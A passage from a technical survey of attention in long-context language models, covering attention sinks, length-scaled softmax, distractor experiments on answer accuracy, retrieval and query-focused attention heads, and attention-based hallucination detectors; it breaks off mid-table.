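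Switching off an attention head is useful because every attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the tokens' representations can become too similar to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread through the other tokens. The change spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token.

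If sinks limit mixing, they should be stronger in models that mix more, and Barbero and colleagues found some evidence of this. They measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 that put, on average, more than 80 percent of their weight on the first token. It was 46 percent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent with 70 billion and 78 percent with 405 billion. The larger models are deeper, but they differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a more controlled test, Barbero and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of text but with different context lengths. Sinks were nearly absent at 128 tokens and much stronger at longer lengths.

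Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that softmax models must attend to an irrelevant token to solve some tasks. In the task studied, the model outputs the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a special trigger token, and zero everywhere else. A head can't produce the zeros by giving the tokens values of zero, because it would then have nothing to average at the trigger. So it has to put its weight on a token that carries no content. The paper shows that any single-layer softmax model with a small enough error almost always puts nearly all its weight on the first token at every position except the trigger. In a model with several layers, this has to happen in at least one layer and at one position.

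To confirm that the cause is the requirement that weights sum to 1, Ran-Milo replaced softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and has no such requirement. This version can solve the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Trained models also showed strong sinks under softmax and none under ReLU. The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo expects almost the same proof to work for retrieving one marked token and ignoring the rest, which is closer to what a model does in a needle test.

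### Sinks and distraction

Weight on a sink should not count as distraction, even though it can lower answer attention as much as weight on a rival statement does. Suppose a head puts half its weight on the correct code, "4821", and half on one other token. If the other token is the rival code, "9064", the output is an equal mix of the two codes' value vectors, and later layers receive as much support for the wrong answer as for the right one. If it is a sink with a value vector near zero, the output is the value vector of "4821" at about half its size, which weakens the support for the right answer but adds no support for a wrong one.

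A head can still fail by attending to the sink when it should attend to the evidence. This could happen even in a context without distractors, so researchers should report the attention weight on the sink separately.

Sinks also make attention noise harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues found that sinks tend to weaken as the input gets longer, as dilution would predict. Some of the weight that an idle head would have placed on the sink then goes to ordinary text. Attention noise can therefore rise in idle heads while the heads that retrieve the evidence work as before.

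### Scaling the scores with length

If the margin has to grow with $\log N$, an obvious remedy is to multiply all scores by a factor that grows with $\log N$. Nakanishi (2025) arrived at this rule by experiment in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, training a 162-million-parameter model with a separate learned multiplier for each context length from 1 to 1,024 tokens. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve, so Scalable-Softmax multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where $n$ is the number of visible tokens and each head learns its own $s$.

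A token whose score exceeds every other score by more than $1/s$ then gets a weight that approaches 1 as the context grows. If the highest and lowest scores differ by less than $1/s$, every weight still approaches zero. In the example below, $s$ is 0.145, so $1/s$ is 6.9, and the multiplier is 1 at 1,000 tokens and 1.5 at 32,000.

| Margin before scaling | Weight at 1,000 tokens | At 32,000 tokens, unscaled | At 32,000 tokens, scaled |
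|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.012 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.085 | 0.84 |

Nakanishi compared Scalable-Softmax with ordinary softmax in models trained on sequences of only 1,024 tokens. In a needle test with a seven-digit number, the Scalable-Softmax model retrieved the number fairly reliably at about ten times that length, while the standard model failed beyond short contexts. At 8,000 tokens, the best heads of the Scalable-Softmax model put a lot of attention weight on the number, while even the best head of the standard model put almost none on it.

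This comparison probably overstates the method's advantage. Before testing, Nakanishi also changed how all the models encode word order, without retraining them, and the standard model performed poorly after that change even in short contexts. Some of its failure at 8,000 tokens may therefore not be due to dilution. Adding the scaling to a finished model, or only for the last eighth of training, gave better retrieval than ordinary softmax but much worse retrieval than scaling from the start.

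Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, explain why the multiplier should be logarithmic rather than larger. In their simplest model, each token has a similarity of 1 to itself and $\rho$ to every other token, and the scores are these similarities times $\gamma\log n$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. If $\gamma$ is below $1/(1-\rho)$, attention becomes nearly uniform as the context grows, and all tokens collapse towards their average. Above that value, each token attends only to itself, so attention does nothing. When similarities vary more, there is an intermediate range of $\gamma$ where each token attends to a small set of relevant ones. Chen and colleagues checked the results by passing random vectors through a single attention layer, which is little evidence about accuracy in a trained model. But several methods already in use scale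 scores this way, including those of Qwen and SWAN-GPT, and YaRN uses a multiplier that grows as $(\log n)^2$.

Other theorists get a multiplier of $\sqrt{\log n}$ by assuming normally distributed scores. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) attributes the difference to the geometry of the competing scores. With normal scores, the gap between the highest score and a typical one already grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$, so multiplying by another $\sqrt{\log n}$ makes it grow as $\log n$. In the model of Chen and colleagues, that gap stays fixed, so the multiplier itself must grow as $\log n$. In both cases the gap after scaling grows as $\log n$, as the dilution formula requires.

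Huang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling*, use a threshold instead of a multiplier. Their heads set every weight to zero unless its score exceeds a threshold that grows as $\sqrt{\log n}$. The remaining weights don't have to sum to 1, so the heads don't need a sink. More than 99 percent of the weights in their models are zero. They prove that the expected number of irrelevant tokens above the threshold stays below a fixed limit at any length. The proof assumes that irrelevant tokens' scores average zero and are rarely extreme, but not that they are normally distributed or independent.

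Rival statements break that assumption, and scaling doesn't help against them. If a rival has the same score as the evidence, any multiplier leaves the two tied, and the evidence can't get more than half the weight. If the rival scores higher by 0.5, it gets 1.6 times as much weight as the evidence without scaling and 2.1 times as much with a multiplier of 1.5. Scaling can keep thousands of sentences about grass from taking most of the weight away from the river's code, but if a head scores the wrong code slightly higher than the right one, scaling widens the gap in weight between them.

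## Does low answer attention predict wrong answers?

In Liu's secret-code experiment, models became less likely to give the right code as the attention weight on the evidence fell. Most of this relationship came from contexts with a rival statement. In contexts without one, answer attention predicted very little about whether the model would give the right code.

### The secret-code trials

For each trial, Liu built four contexts around the same evidence and question.

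| Context | Text around the evidence |
|---|---|
| Short | None |
| Neutral | Random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence |
| Competing | Statements in the format of the evidence, each about a noun drawn at random from a list of 51 |
| Masked | Filler that the model cannot attend to |

The neutral, competing and masked contexts have the same length and put the evidence in the same place. In the masked context, the hidden tokens still count towards the position numbers that encode the distance between tokens, so the evidence is as far from the question as in the other two.

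The noun in the question is also on the list, so about one competing statement in 51 is a rival statement. On average, contexts of 2,048 tokens contain 3.2 rival statements and contexts of 32,768 tokens contain 50.5. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more contains at least one.

Liu measured the harm as a loss,

$$\text{loss} = \log\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p},$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability of the right code in the short context and $p$ is its probability in the longer one. A loss of 0.69 means that the added text halved the probability, and a loss of 2.3 means that it cut the probability to a tenth.

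On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with random numbers and 4.76 with competing statements. The competing statements lowered the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 100. Neutral filler was also nearly harmless on three of the other four models, at lengths up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 91 percent at 2,048 tokens.

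Rivals caused almost all the harm from competing statements. In contexts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97 to 100 percent accurate without a rival and 25 to 52 percent accurate with at least one. Liu also inserted up to five statements about other nouns, but the number of these statements explained at most 0.3 percent of the variance in loss.

Some of the loss from rivals is unavoidable because nothing in the context marks one code as the right one. The best strategy is to split the probability evenly between the codes, which gives a loss of $\log(n+1)$ with $n$ rivals if the model is certain of the code in the short context. The table compares this with the mean loss of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

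| Rival statements | Measured loss | Loss from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

The measured loss is roughly twice as large, but overconfidence alone could explain this. A model that picks one of two codes at random and gives it 95 percent probability has a mean loss of about 1.5.

### Attention as a predictor

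Liu fitted straight lines that predict loss from either the logarithm of one over answer attention or the logarithm of context length. $R^2$ measures how well each line fits. It is the share of the variance in loss that the line accounts for.

| Model | Trials | $R^2$ of answer attention | $R^2$ of length | Slope for answer attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 1.40 |
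| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 2.22 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 1.68 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 2.75 |

Answer attention predicts the loss far better than length does on every model. But even on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the fit is best, knowing the answer attention reduces the typical error in predicting the loss by only about a third.

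The slopes are all above 1, so the probability of the right code falls more than proportionally as answer attention falls. Halving answer attention divides that probability by almost 5 on Qwen2.5-1.5B and by about 16 on OLMo-2-1B.

The trials in the table add up to 126,473, the number in Liu's abstract, and all of them use contexts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Length varies only fourfold in this range, so it has little chance to explain the results. Liu has fewer results for longer contexts, but they show the same pattern. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, answer attention explained about a third of the variance in loss on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B, while length explained at most 3 percent.

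A straight line also fits the data imperfectly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until answer attention falls to about 0.35, roughly half its level in the short context, and then rises steeply. This is possibly because the evidence can lose a lot of attention and still get more than any other single part of the context. Other models also have thresholds, but at different values.

In contexts without a rival, answer attention explains only 2 to 10 percent of the variance in loss. The losses there are small, so there is little variance to explain. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about whether attention matters when a model simply loses track of a fact.

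It is also unclear how much attention adds to knowing the number of rivals. Once answer attention is in the fit, adding the number of rivals raises $R^2$ by at most 0.04, so attention captures nearly everything the count does. Liu does not report how much attention adds once the count is in the fit. If it adds little, the count would predict about as well as attention and be simpler to measure.

### Losses without any distractors

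Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion about length in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They split short problems into evidence and a question, then inserted filler between them. Their tasks were GSM8K, MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions, HumanEval's programming problems, and adding up three variables from a list of 50.

Du and colleagues first used essays as filler and, in a separate test, asked the models to recite the evidence and question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems without error, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 percent lower than without filler. The researchers then replaced the essays with whitespace, and finally masked all the filler. Accuracy still fell with 30,000 masked tokens.

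| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no filler | Points lost | Mistral-7B, no filler | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

The models can't attend to the filler in these contexts, so attention noise from it is zero. Something other than attention noise must have caused the extra errors.

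Liu argues that the cause is the masking itself. On the secret-code task, masking 32,000 tokens of random numbers lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same numbers did not lower it when the model could see them. The dilution formula predicts the opposite, since masking removes thousands of tokens from the softmax denominator. In training, a token at position 30,000 has about 30,000 visible tokens before it. In a masked context it has perhaps a few hundred, followed by a huge gap in the position numbers that the model has never encountered.

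Du and colleagues also attribute the losses to how models learn about positions during training. The dispute is over whether ordinary long text causes the same problem. Liu's control with visible filler is good evidence that it doesn't when the task is to copy a code.

The evidence is more mixed for reasoning. Liu repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, and accuracy fell by 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

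| Filler, 4,096 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked | 53.9% |
| Visible whitespace | 36.0% |

Whitespace did much more harm than neutral text, so it is a poor way to isolate the effect of length. This weakens another of Du and colleagues' experiments, in which they put whitespace before the evidence so that the evidence stayed next to the question. Llama's performance still fell by up to 20 percent, but the whitespace itself, rather than the length, may have caused the drop.

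Liu calls the masking result the only remaining evidence that length alone hurts performance. This seems too strong, because Du and colleagues also found large losses with unmasked essays. Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 70.6 percent without filler to 35.5 percent with 26,250 tokens of essays. The essays are more varied than random numbers and may distract the model, but they hardly resemble a school mathematics problem.

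Reasoning may be more fragile than copying because it takes more steps, and one mistake can spoil the answer. A model can copy a code by finding one fact, but to solve a word problem it has to find several facts and combine them. In an example from Du and colleagues, the problem gives $x_1 = 100$, $x_2 = x_1$ and $x_3 = x_2 + 46$ and asks for $x_3$. With 25,000 spaces in the prompt, the model worked out that $x_2$ is 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of $x_2$ and couldn't answer. Measuring answer attention before the first word of the reply would probably have missed this error.

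Du and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having Mistral recite the relevant text and then solve the problem from the recitation, without the long context. GSM8K accuracy at 26,250 tokens rose from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. Larger closed models lost less in the whitespace tests. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K and none on the task of adding variables. Gemini 2.0 did 6 to 9 points better on GSM8K with whitespace.

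### Competition at a fixed length

Random numbers and secret codes are unlike most text that people give to models. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic comparison in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and puts them in the model's context.

They used questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and gave the model 20 snippets of 50 words each, only one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the top results of a keyword search for the question. In the control version, they kept four of those and replaced the other 15 with passages that ranked far lower. The two versions were nearly the same length. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct one exactly.

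| Context | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet with the answer only | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| 4 hard and 15 low-ranked distractors | 30.5% | 26.5% |
| 19 hard distractors | 24.5% | 22.0% |

Replacing the hard distractors recovered about a fifth of Phi-2's loss and 15 percent of Qwen's, though the confidence interval for Qwen includes zero. The results are clearer on a score that gives partial credit for overlapping words, where the replacement recovered 23 percent of the loss for both models. Competition therefore contributes to the loss at a fixed length, but the experiment doesn't show that length caused the rest, since four hard distractors remained in the control version.

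With 80-word snippets, the replacement didn't improve Qwen's exact matches. But in a similar test with snippets of that length, 19 hard distractors had lowered the score by only 1.5 points, so there was almost nothing to recover. Repantis and colleagues did not measure attention.

Competition played a larger role in a comparison with images. *Back to the Question* (2026) tested models that answer questions about one image among several. Adding five distractor images lowered accuracy by about 13 points. Most of that loss disappeared when black images of the same size replaced the distractors, and the paper attributes about 76 percent of the loss to the distractors' content. The share due to content would be even higher if black images do some harm themselves, as whitespace does in text, which they might.

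### A small share of hard distractors

*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) varied the share of hard distractors, which were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic without the answer, in contexts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each context also contained one passage with the answer. The rest was weaker material, either easy filler (repeated sentences about grass and sky) or random Wikipedia passages.

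They also measured attention scores in the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that attend most to the passage with the answer. On average, that passage scored 7 to 10 higher than easy filler but only 2 to 3 higher than hard distractors. A token of a hard distractor received, on average, about 340 times as much attention weight as a token of easy filler. So if hard distractors make up 10 percent of the irrelevant text, they receive about 97 percent of the weight on that text.

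Their formula for answer attention extends the dilution formula to two kinds of irrelevant text. With $T_a$ tokens in the answer's passage, $T_d$ irrelevant tokens and a share $p$ of hard distractors, answer attention is

$$a(p) = \frac{T_a}{T_a + (1-p)\,T_d\,e^{-m_e} + p\,T_d\,e^{-m_h}},$$

where $m_e$ and $m_h$ are the margins of the answer's passage over easy filler and hard distractors. (The version in the paper treats the answer's passage as a single token. Correcting this raises the estimates, but the curve still falls fastest at the start.)

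The estimates below use 125 tokens for the answer's passage, 128,000 irrelevant tokens, and margins of 8.5 and 2.5, which are in the middle of the measured ranges. They ignore the attention sink and differences in score within a passage. The accuracies are for Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions, with 128,000 tokens of context.

| Share of hard distractors | Estimated answer attention | Measured accuracy |
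|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.49 | 85.5% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 72.5% |
| 100% | 0.01 | 62.0% |

Accuracy falls by 25 points in total, and 14.5 of those come from the first 10 percent of hard distractors. The estimated attention drops even faster. The model still answers most questions correctly when the estimate is only 0.01, although it may have learned some of the answers in training.

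Ten percent of 128,000 tokens is also a lot of text, about 100 passages. In contexts of 4,000 tokens, 10 percent is only about three passages, and that many hard distractors did not lower the model's accuracy. Smaller models are more sensitive to hard distractors. At 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.2-1B lost 10.5 points when 20 percent of the irrelevant text was hard and 18.5 points when all of it was. This may explain why Repantis and colleagues recovered so little by replacing 15 of 19 hard distractors in contexts for small models.

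The results with easy filler alone are another test of whether added length has little effect on accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions fell only from 89.0 percent at 4,000 tokens to 87.0 percent at 128,000, which agrees with Liu. But Llama-3.2-1B's fell from 76.0 to 55.5 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 84.5 to 68.0 percent. Long neutral text can evidently reduce accuracy considerably even when the model only has to find and use one passage.

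Length also affected accuracy in contaminated contexts. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues kept about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors and removed random Wikipedia passages, which shortened the context from 131,000 tokens to 47,000. Accuracy rose. If the hard distractors already received almost all the attention on irrelevant text, removing the random passages should have changed answer attention very little. Either random passages attract much more attention than sentences about grass, or length lowers accuracy in a way that answer attention doesn't measure.

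Removing hard distractors and removing random passages improved accuracy by nearly the same amount until the context was down to 47,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by shortening the context. But the two methods started from opposite mixtures, and by 47,000 tokens their shares of hard distractors were similar (44 and 56 percent), so similar accuracy there is unsurprising. At 27,000 tokens the shares were 3 and 97 percent, and removing hard distractors worked clearly better.

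### Attention in right and wrong answers

Gao and colleagues compare averages and do not report whether individual wrong answers had lower answer attention. Lee and colleagues compare right and wrong answers, but they measure attention to the distractor instead of the evidence.

NoisyBench adds distractors to 11 existing tests of reasoning, question answering, alignment and tool use. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell by 9.0 percent with random documents, 19.6 percent with random chat and 38.3 percent with text written to resemble the question. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had the largest drop, 80.6 percent, with text written to resemble the question. These averages are harmonic means, which depend heavily on the lowest score, and this model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an arithmetic mean, its drop is about 45 percent.

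Lee and colleagues compared attention on a separate set of simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant numbers added. In one problem, the user has a cat and a dog, and the prompt adds a probability that the two have certain weights. Qwen3-4B-Thinking attended more to the distractor when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The paper shows this difference in a figure but gives no numbers for it in the text, so it is hard to say how well attention would predict an error.

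The right and wrong answers also came from different problems. A longer or more confusing distractor could attract more attention, and the problem containing it could be harder for other reasons. Lee and colleagues found on NoisyBench that models write longer chains of reasoning when a distractor is more similar to the question. They acknowledge that a model may then attend to the distractor because it is checking whether the distractor matters.

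Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose a different measure in *LongRM*, a paper on models that judge other models' answers. For each head, they take the $k$ tokens with the most attention weight and calculate what fraction of the evidence tokens is among them. They do the same for tokens of interfering facts and average both fractions over heads. They write that misplaced attention leads to wrong answers, but they report no figure relating the measure to accuracy.

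In some tasks, models attend to the right place almost as often when they answer wrongly as when they answer correctly. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) tested whether models could recognise that an item matched an earlier one. When models correctly reported a match, the relevant attention heads located the earlier item in a median of 88 to 91 percent of trials. When models missed a match, those heads attended elsewhere in 7 to 16 percent of cases, depending on the difficulty. Checking for low attention to the earlier item would therefore have detected few of these errors.

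### Ranking contexts by risk

A correlation like Liu's can help a researcher rank contexts by risk for one model and one task. Suppose the researcher picks two trials at random and guesses that the one with lower answer attention has the greater loss. If both quantities were normally distributed, this guess would be right about 78 percent of the time with an $R^2$ of 0.58, and about 70 percent with an $R^2$ of 0.35. In contexts without a rival, it would be right only 55 to 60 percent of the time. These figures are rough because the real relationship has a threshold.

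The threshold of 0.35 doesn't apply to other models or ways of measuring, because it depends on Liu's choice of eight heads and on counting the whole evidence sentence. The standard model of Ye and colleagues had answer attention between 0.03 and 0.09, so the threshold would predict failure everywhere, yet that model scored perfectly in their single-needle test at 4,000 tokens. An average over many contexts also doesn't necessarily show which of two models is better, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) found that a model's rate of attention degradation did not predict its retrieval accuracy.

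Measuring answer attention also requires knowing which tokens are the evidence. This is easy in an experiment, but someone who asks a model to search a case file usually doesn't know where the answer is. Output confidence can be measured without knowing this, and Lee and colleagues found that models became less certain as the number of distractors grew. Liu does not test whether answer attention predicts errors better than output confidence does.

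The correlation doesn't show that low answer attention causes the errors. A rival statement takes attention from the evidence and also gives the model a wrong code to copy, so answer attention and accuracy would fall together even if the loss of attention did no harm by itself. Liu changed the contexts but never changed the attention weights separately. Gao and colleagues tried to sharpen attention in Llama-3.1-8B by lowering the softmax temperature from 1 to 0.9, and accuracy fell at every share of hard distractors. They suggest that this disrupted a model trained at a temperature of 1. If so, we can learn little from the result about how giving the evidence more weight affects accuracy.

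## Which attention heads should be read?

Only a few percent of a model's attention heads regularly retrieve information from the context. Attention averaged over all heads therefore changes little when those few stop attending to the evidence. Reading only the heads that retrieve is usually better, but the result then depends on how the researcher identifies them.

Suppose a model has 100 heads. Five put 0.6 of their weight on the evidence, and the other 95 do other work and put 0.01 there. The average is

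$$\frac{5 \times 0.6 + 95 \times 0.01}{100} \approx 0.04.$$

If a distractor takes half of the weight that the five heads put on the evidence, their average falls from 0.6 to 0.3, but the average over all 100 heads falls only to 0.025. If the other 95 heads rise from 0.01 to 0.026 at the same time, the overall average doesn't fall.

There is some evidence that distraction works through a small group of heads. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces it to "contextual heads", which give relevant text too little attention when the model is distracted.

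An average over all heads can still be informative if the measure compares two pieces of text within each head. *When Context Changes* (2026) studies conversations in which a new value replaces an old one. For each head, it divides the weight on old values by the weight on old and current values together. In Qwen, this share, averaged over all heads, was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for correct ones, after adjusting for prompt length. The division removes the attention sink from the measure, and a head with little weight on either value no longer pulls the average towards zero.

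### Heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for heads that copy. They gave each model about 600 needle tests, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. By their definition, a head copies a token when two things are true: the token with the head's highest attention weight is in the needle, and it is the same token that the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies,

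$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|},$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its average score is above 0.1.

In models from four families, only 3 to 6 percent of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. In a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, 12 of the 1,024 heads copied at least one token in every context.

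The score depends on which token gets the most weight, but not on how much it gets. A head that puts 0.5 of its weight on the attention sink and 0.4 on the right token scores zero, although its answer attention is high.

To test whether the models need these heads, Wu and colleagues removed them and ran needle tests that they had not used to find the heads. Removing the top 50 heads, about 5 percent of the total, brought every model's score below 50. Removing other heads at random lowered scores much less. One needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco on a sunny day. With some of the retrieval heads removed, the model's answer included the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them removed, the model wrote a fluent but wrong answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

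Removing retrieval heads also hurt performance on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered the F1 score, which gives credit for overlapping words, by 9.2 percent in one comparison and 23.1 percent in another. It hurt step-by-step reasoning too, but made little difference when the model answered exam and mathematics questions directly.

Random heads are a weak baseline because most heads contribute little to a needle test. The experiment shows that the models need the retrieval heads, but it doesn't rule out that they need others too.

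When an intact model copied the wrong part of the haystack, its retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong place. When it made something up, they mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. Answer attention would be low in both cases, but attention noise in these heads would be high only in the first, so both measures are worth reading from the same heads.

Wu and colleagues found nearly the same retrieval heads in a base model and its fine-tuned versions, with a correlation above 0.8 between their scores. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, so a researcher has to find the heads again for each family. The low correlation doesn't show that the families retrieve differently, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

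### Heads that attend to the evidence

A model can use a fact without copying its words, for example by paraphrasing it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore score heads by how much attention they pay to the evidence:

$$\text{score}_h = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i \in Q}\sum_{j \in E} a^{h}_{i,j},$$

where $Q$ is the set of question tokens, $E$ is the evidence and $a^{h}_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ from token $i$. This is answer attention for a single head, but averaged over every token of the question instead of measured from one reading position. To find the heads, Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories from a test named LongMemEval.

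In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this score were also among the top 32 by copying. Removing the 32 query-focused heads made the model fail needle tests almost completely. Removing the 32 copying heads did much less harm, even though Zhang and colleagues had used needle tests to find them.

They also used the heads to retrieve passages, ranking each passage by the attention it received from the question. The table shows the percentage of relevant passages that this method found in LongMemEval.

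| Heads | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| 16 copying heads | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| 16 query-focused heads | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The average over all heads contains some signal, since it beats 16 random heads. If 5 percent of heads retrieve, a random set of 16 will contain fewer than one of them on average.

The query-focused heads differ from the copying heads in both the scoring rule and the data used to find them. When Zhang and colleagues applied their scoring rule to needle tests, Qwen found 79.7 percent of the passages. The new rule therefore accounts for 9 of the 12.5 points that Qwen gained, and the more realistic questions account for the rest. For Llama, the gain was smaller, and the rule accounts for about half of it.

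But this rule has a weakness that matters for distraction, which Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*. It rewards attention to the evidence without penalising attention to distractors. Suppose head A puts 0.50 of its weight on the evidence and 0.45 on a near-copy, while head B puts 0.30 on the evidence and 0.02 on the near-copy. Zhang and colleagues' rule prefers A, although B is much better at telling the two apart. Tran and colleagues instead use

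$$S_h = \frac{e^{s^+/t}}{e^{s^+/t} + \sum_i e^{s^-_i/t}},$$

where $s^+$ is the head's weight on the relevant passage, $s^-_i$ is its weight on distractor $i$, and $t$ is a constant. With one distractor, this score depends only on the difference between the two weights, so it prefers B.

The difference is largest on Quora, where the task is to find duplicates of a question among many similar ones. The table gives a standard ranking score, and higher is better.

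| Heads | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Granite-3.2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 81.1 | 78.7 | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| 8 query-focused heads | 71.5 | 74.6 | 61.0 | 79.8 |
| 8 contrastive heads | 85.2 | 82.3 | 81.2 | 80.1 |

On this task, the query-focused heads did worse than all heads together in every model. The contrastive heads did best in three of the four models, but no method improved on an ordinary search program's original ordering of the questions, which scored 86.7.

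The best heads for search are not necessarily the best for studying distraction. Contrastive heads will tend to show little attention noise because Tran and colleagues chose them for ignoring distractors. If a model's errors come from heads like A, someone who reads only heads like B could miss their source. Liu's method of choosing eight heads can't distinguish A from B because the short context contains no distractors.

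### Heads that change from token to token

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) question whether any fixed set of heads is adequate. They applied the copying test separately to each token a model wrote. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once.

They compared the heads active at each token with the 20 heads that copied most often overall. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either set, averaged 0.35. With 13 active heads, this means that roughly two thirds of them were among the 20.

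When Lin and colleagues enlarged the fixed set to 100 heads, the overlap fell to 0.12. If the set had contained all 13 active heads, the overlap would still have been only 0.13, so an overlap of 0.12 means that it contained about 95 percent of them. This contradicts Lin and colleagues' conclusion that even a broader fixed set misses most of the active heads.

A fixed set of 20 heads misses about a third of the active ones. A set of 100 includes nearly all of them, but about 87 of its heads are idle at any given token, which dilutes the average again.

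Lin and colleagues also removed the active heads at each token, which did more harm than removing the same number of heads that copied most often overall. But the comparison favours the active heads, because the procedure first runs the model to see which heads copy the right token, then removes exactly those heads and runs it again.

### Learned detectors

Instead of choosing heads by a rule, researchers can train a classifier to decide how much each head matters. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, did this to detect statements that the supplied text doesn't support. For each head, they compare the average weight per token on the context, $\bar{a}_{\text{context}}$, with the average weight per token on the text the model has generated so far, $\bar{a}_{\text{new}}$:

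$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{context}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{context}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}}.$$

The ratio depends on length because it uses weight per token. If 1,000 context tokens get 0.8 of a head's weight and 50 generated tokens get 0.2, the ratio is 0.17. If the reply grows to 100 tokens and these totals stay the same, the ratio rises to 0.29.

Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and fed the averages into a linear classifier, which learns a positive or negative coefficient for each head. They trained it on answers and summaries by Llama-2-7B-Chat, in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. In a check of 70 summaries, human judgements agreed with GPT-4o's 97 percent of the time.

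The table compares Lookback Lens with a classifier that uses the model's internal representation at layer 28. The scores are AUROC, the chance, as a percentage, that a detector ranks a random supported stretch of text above a random unsupported one. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

| Detector and unit of text | Questions to questions | Questions to summaries | Summaries to summaries | Summaries to questions |
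|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, marked stretches | 91.2 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 82.0 |
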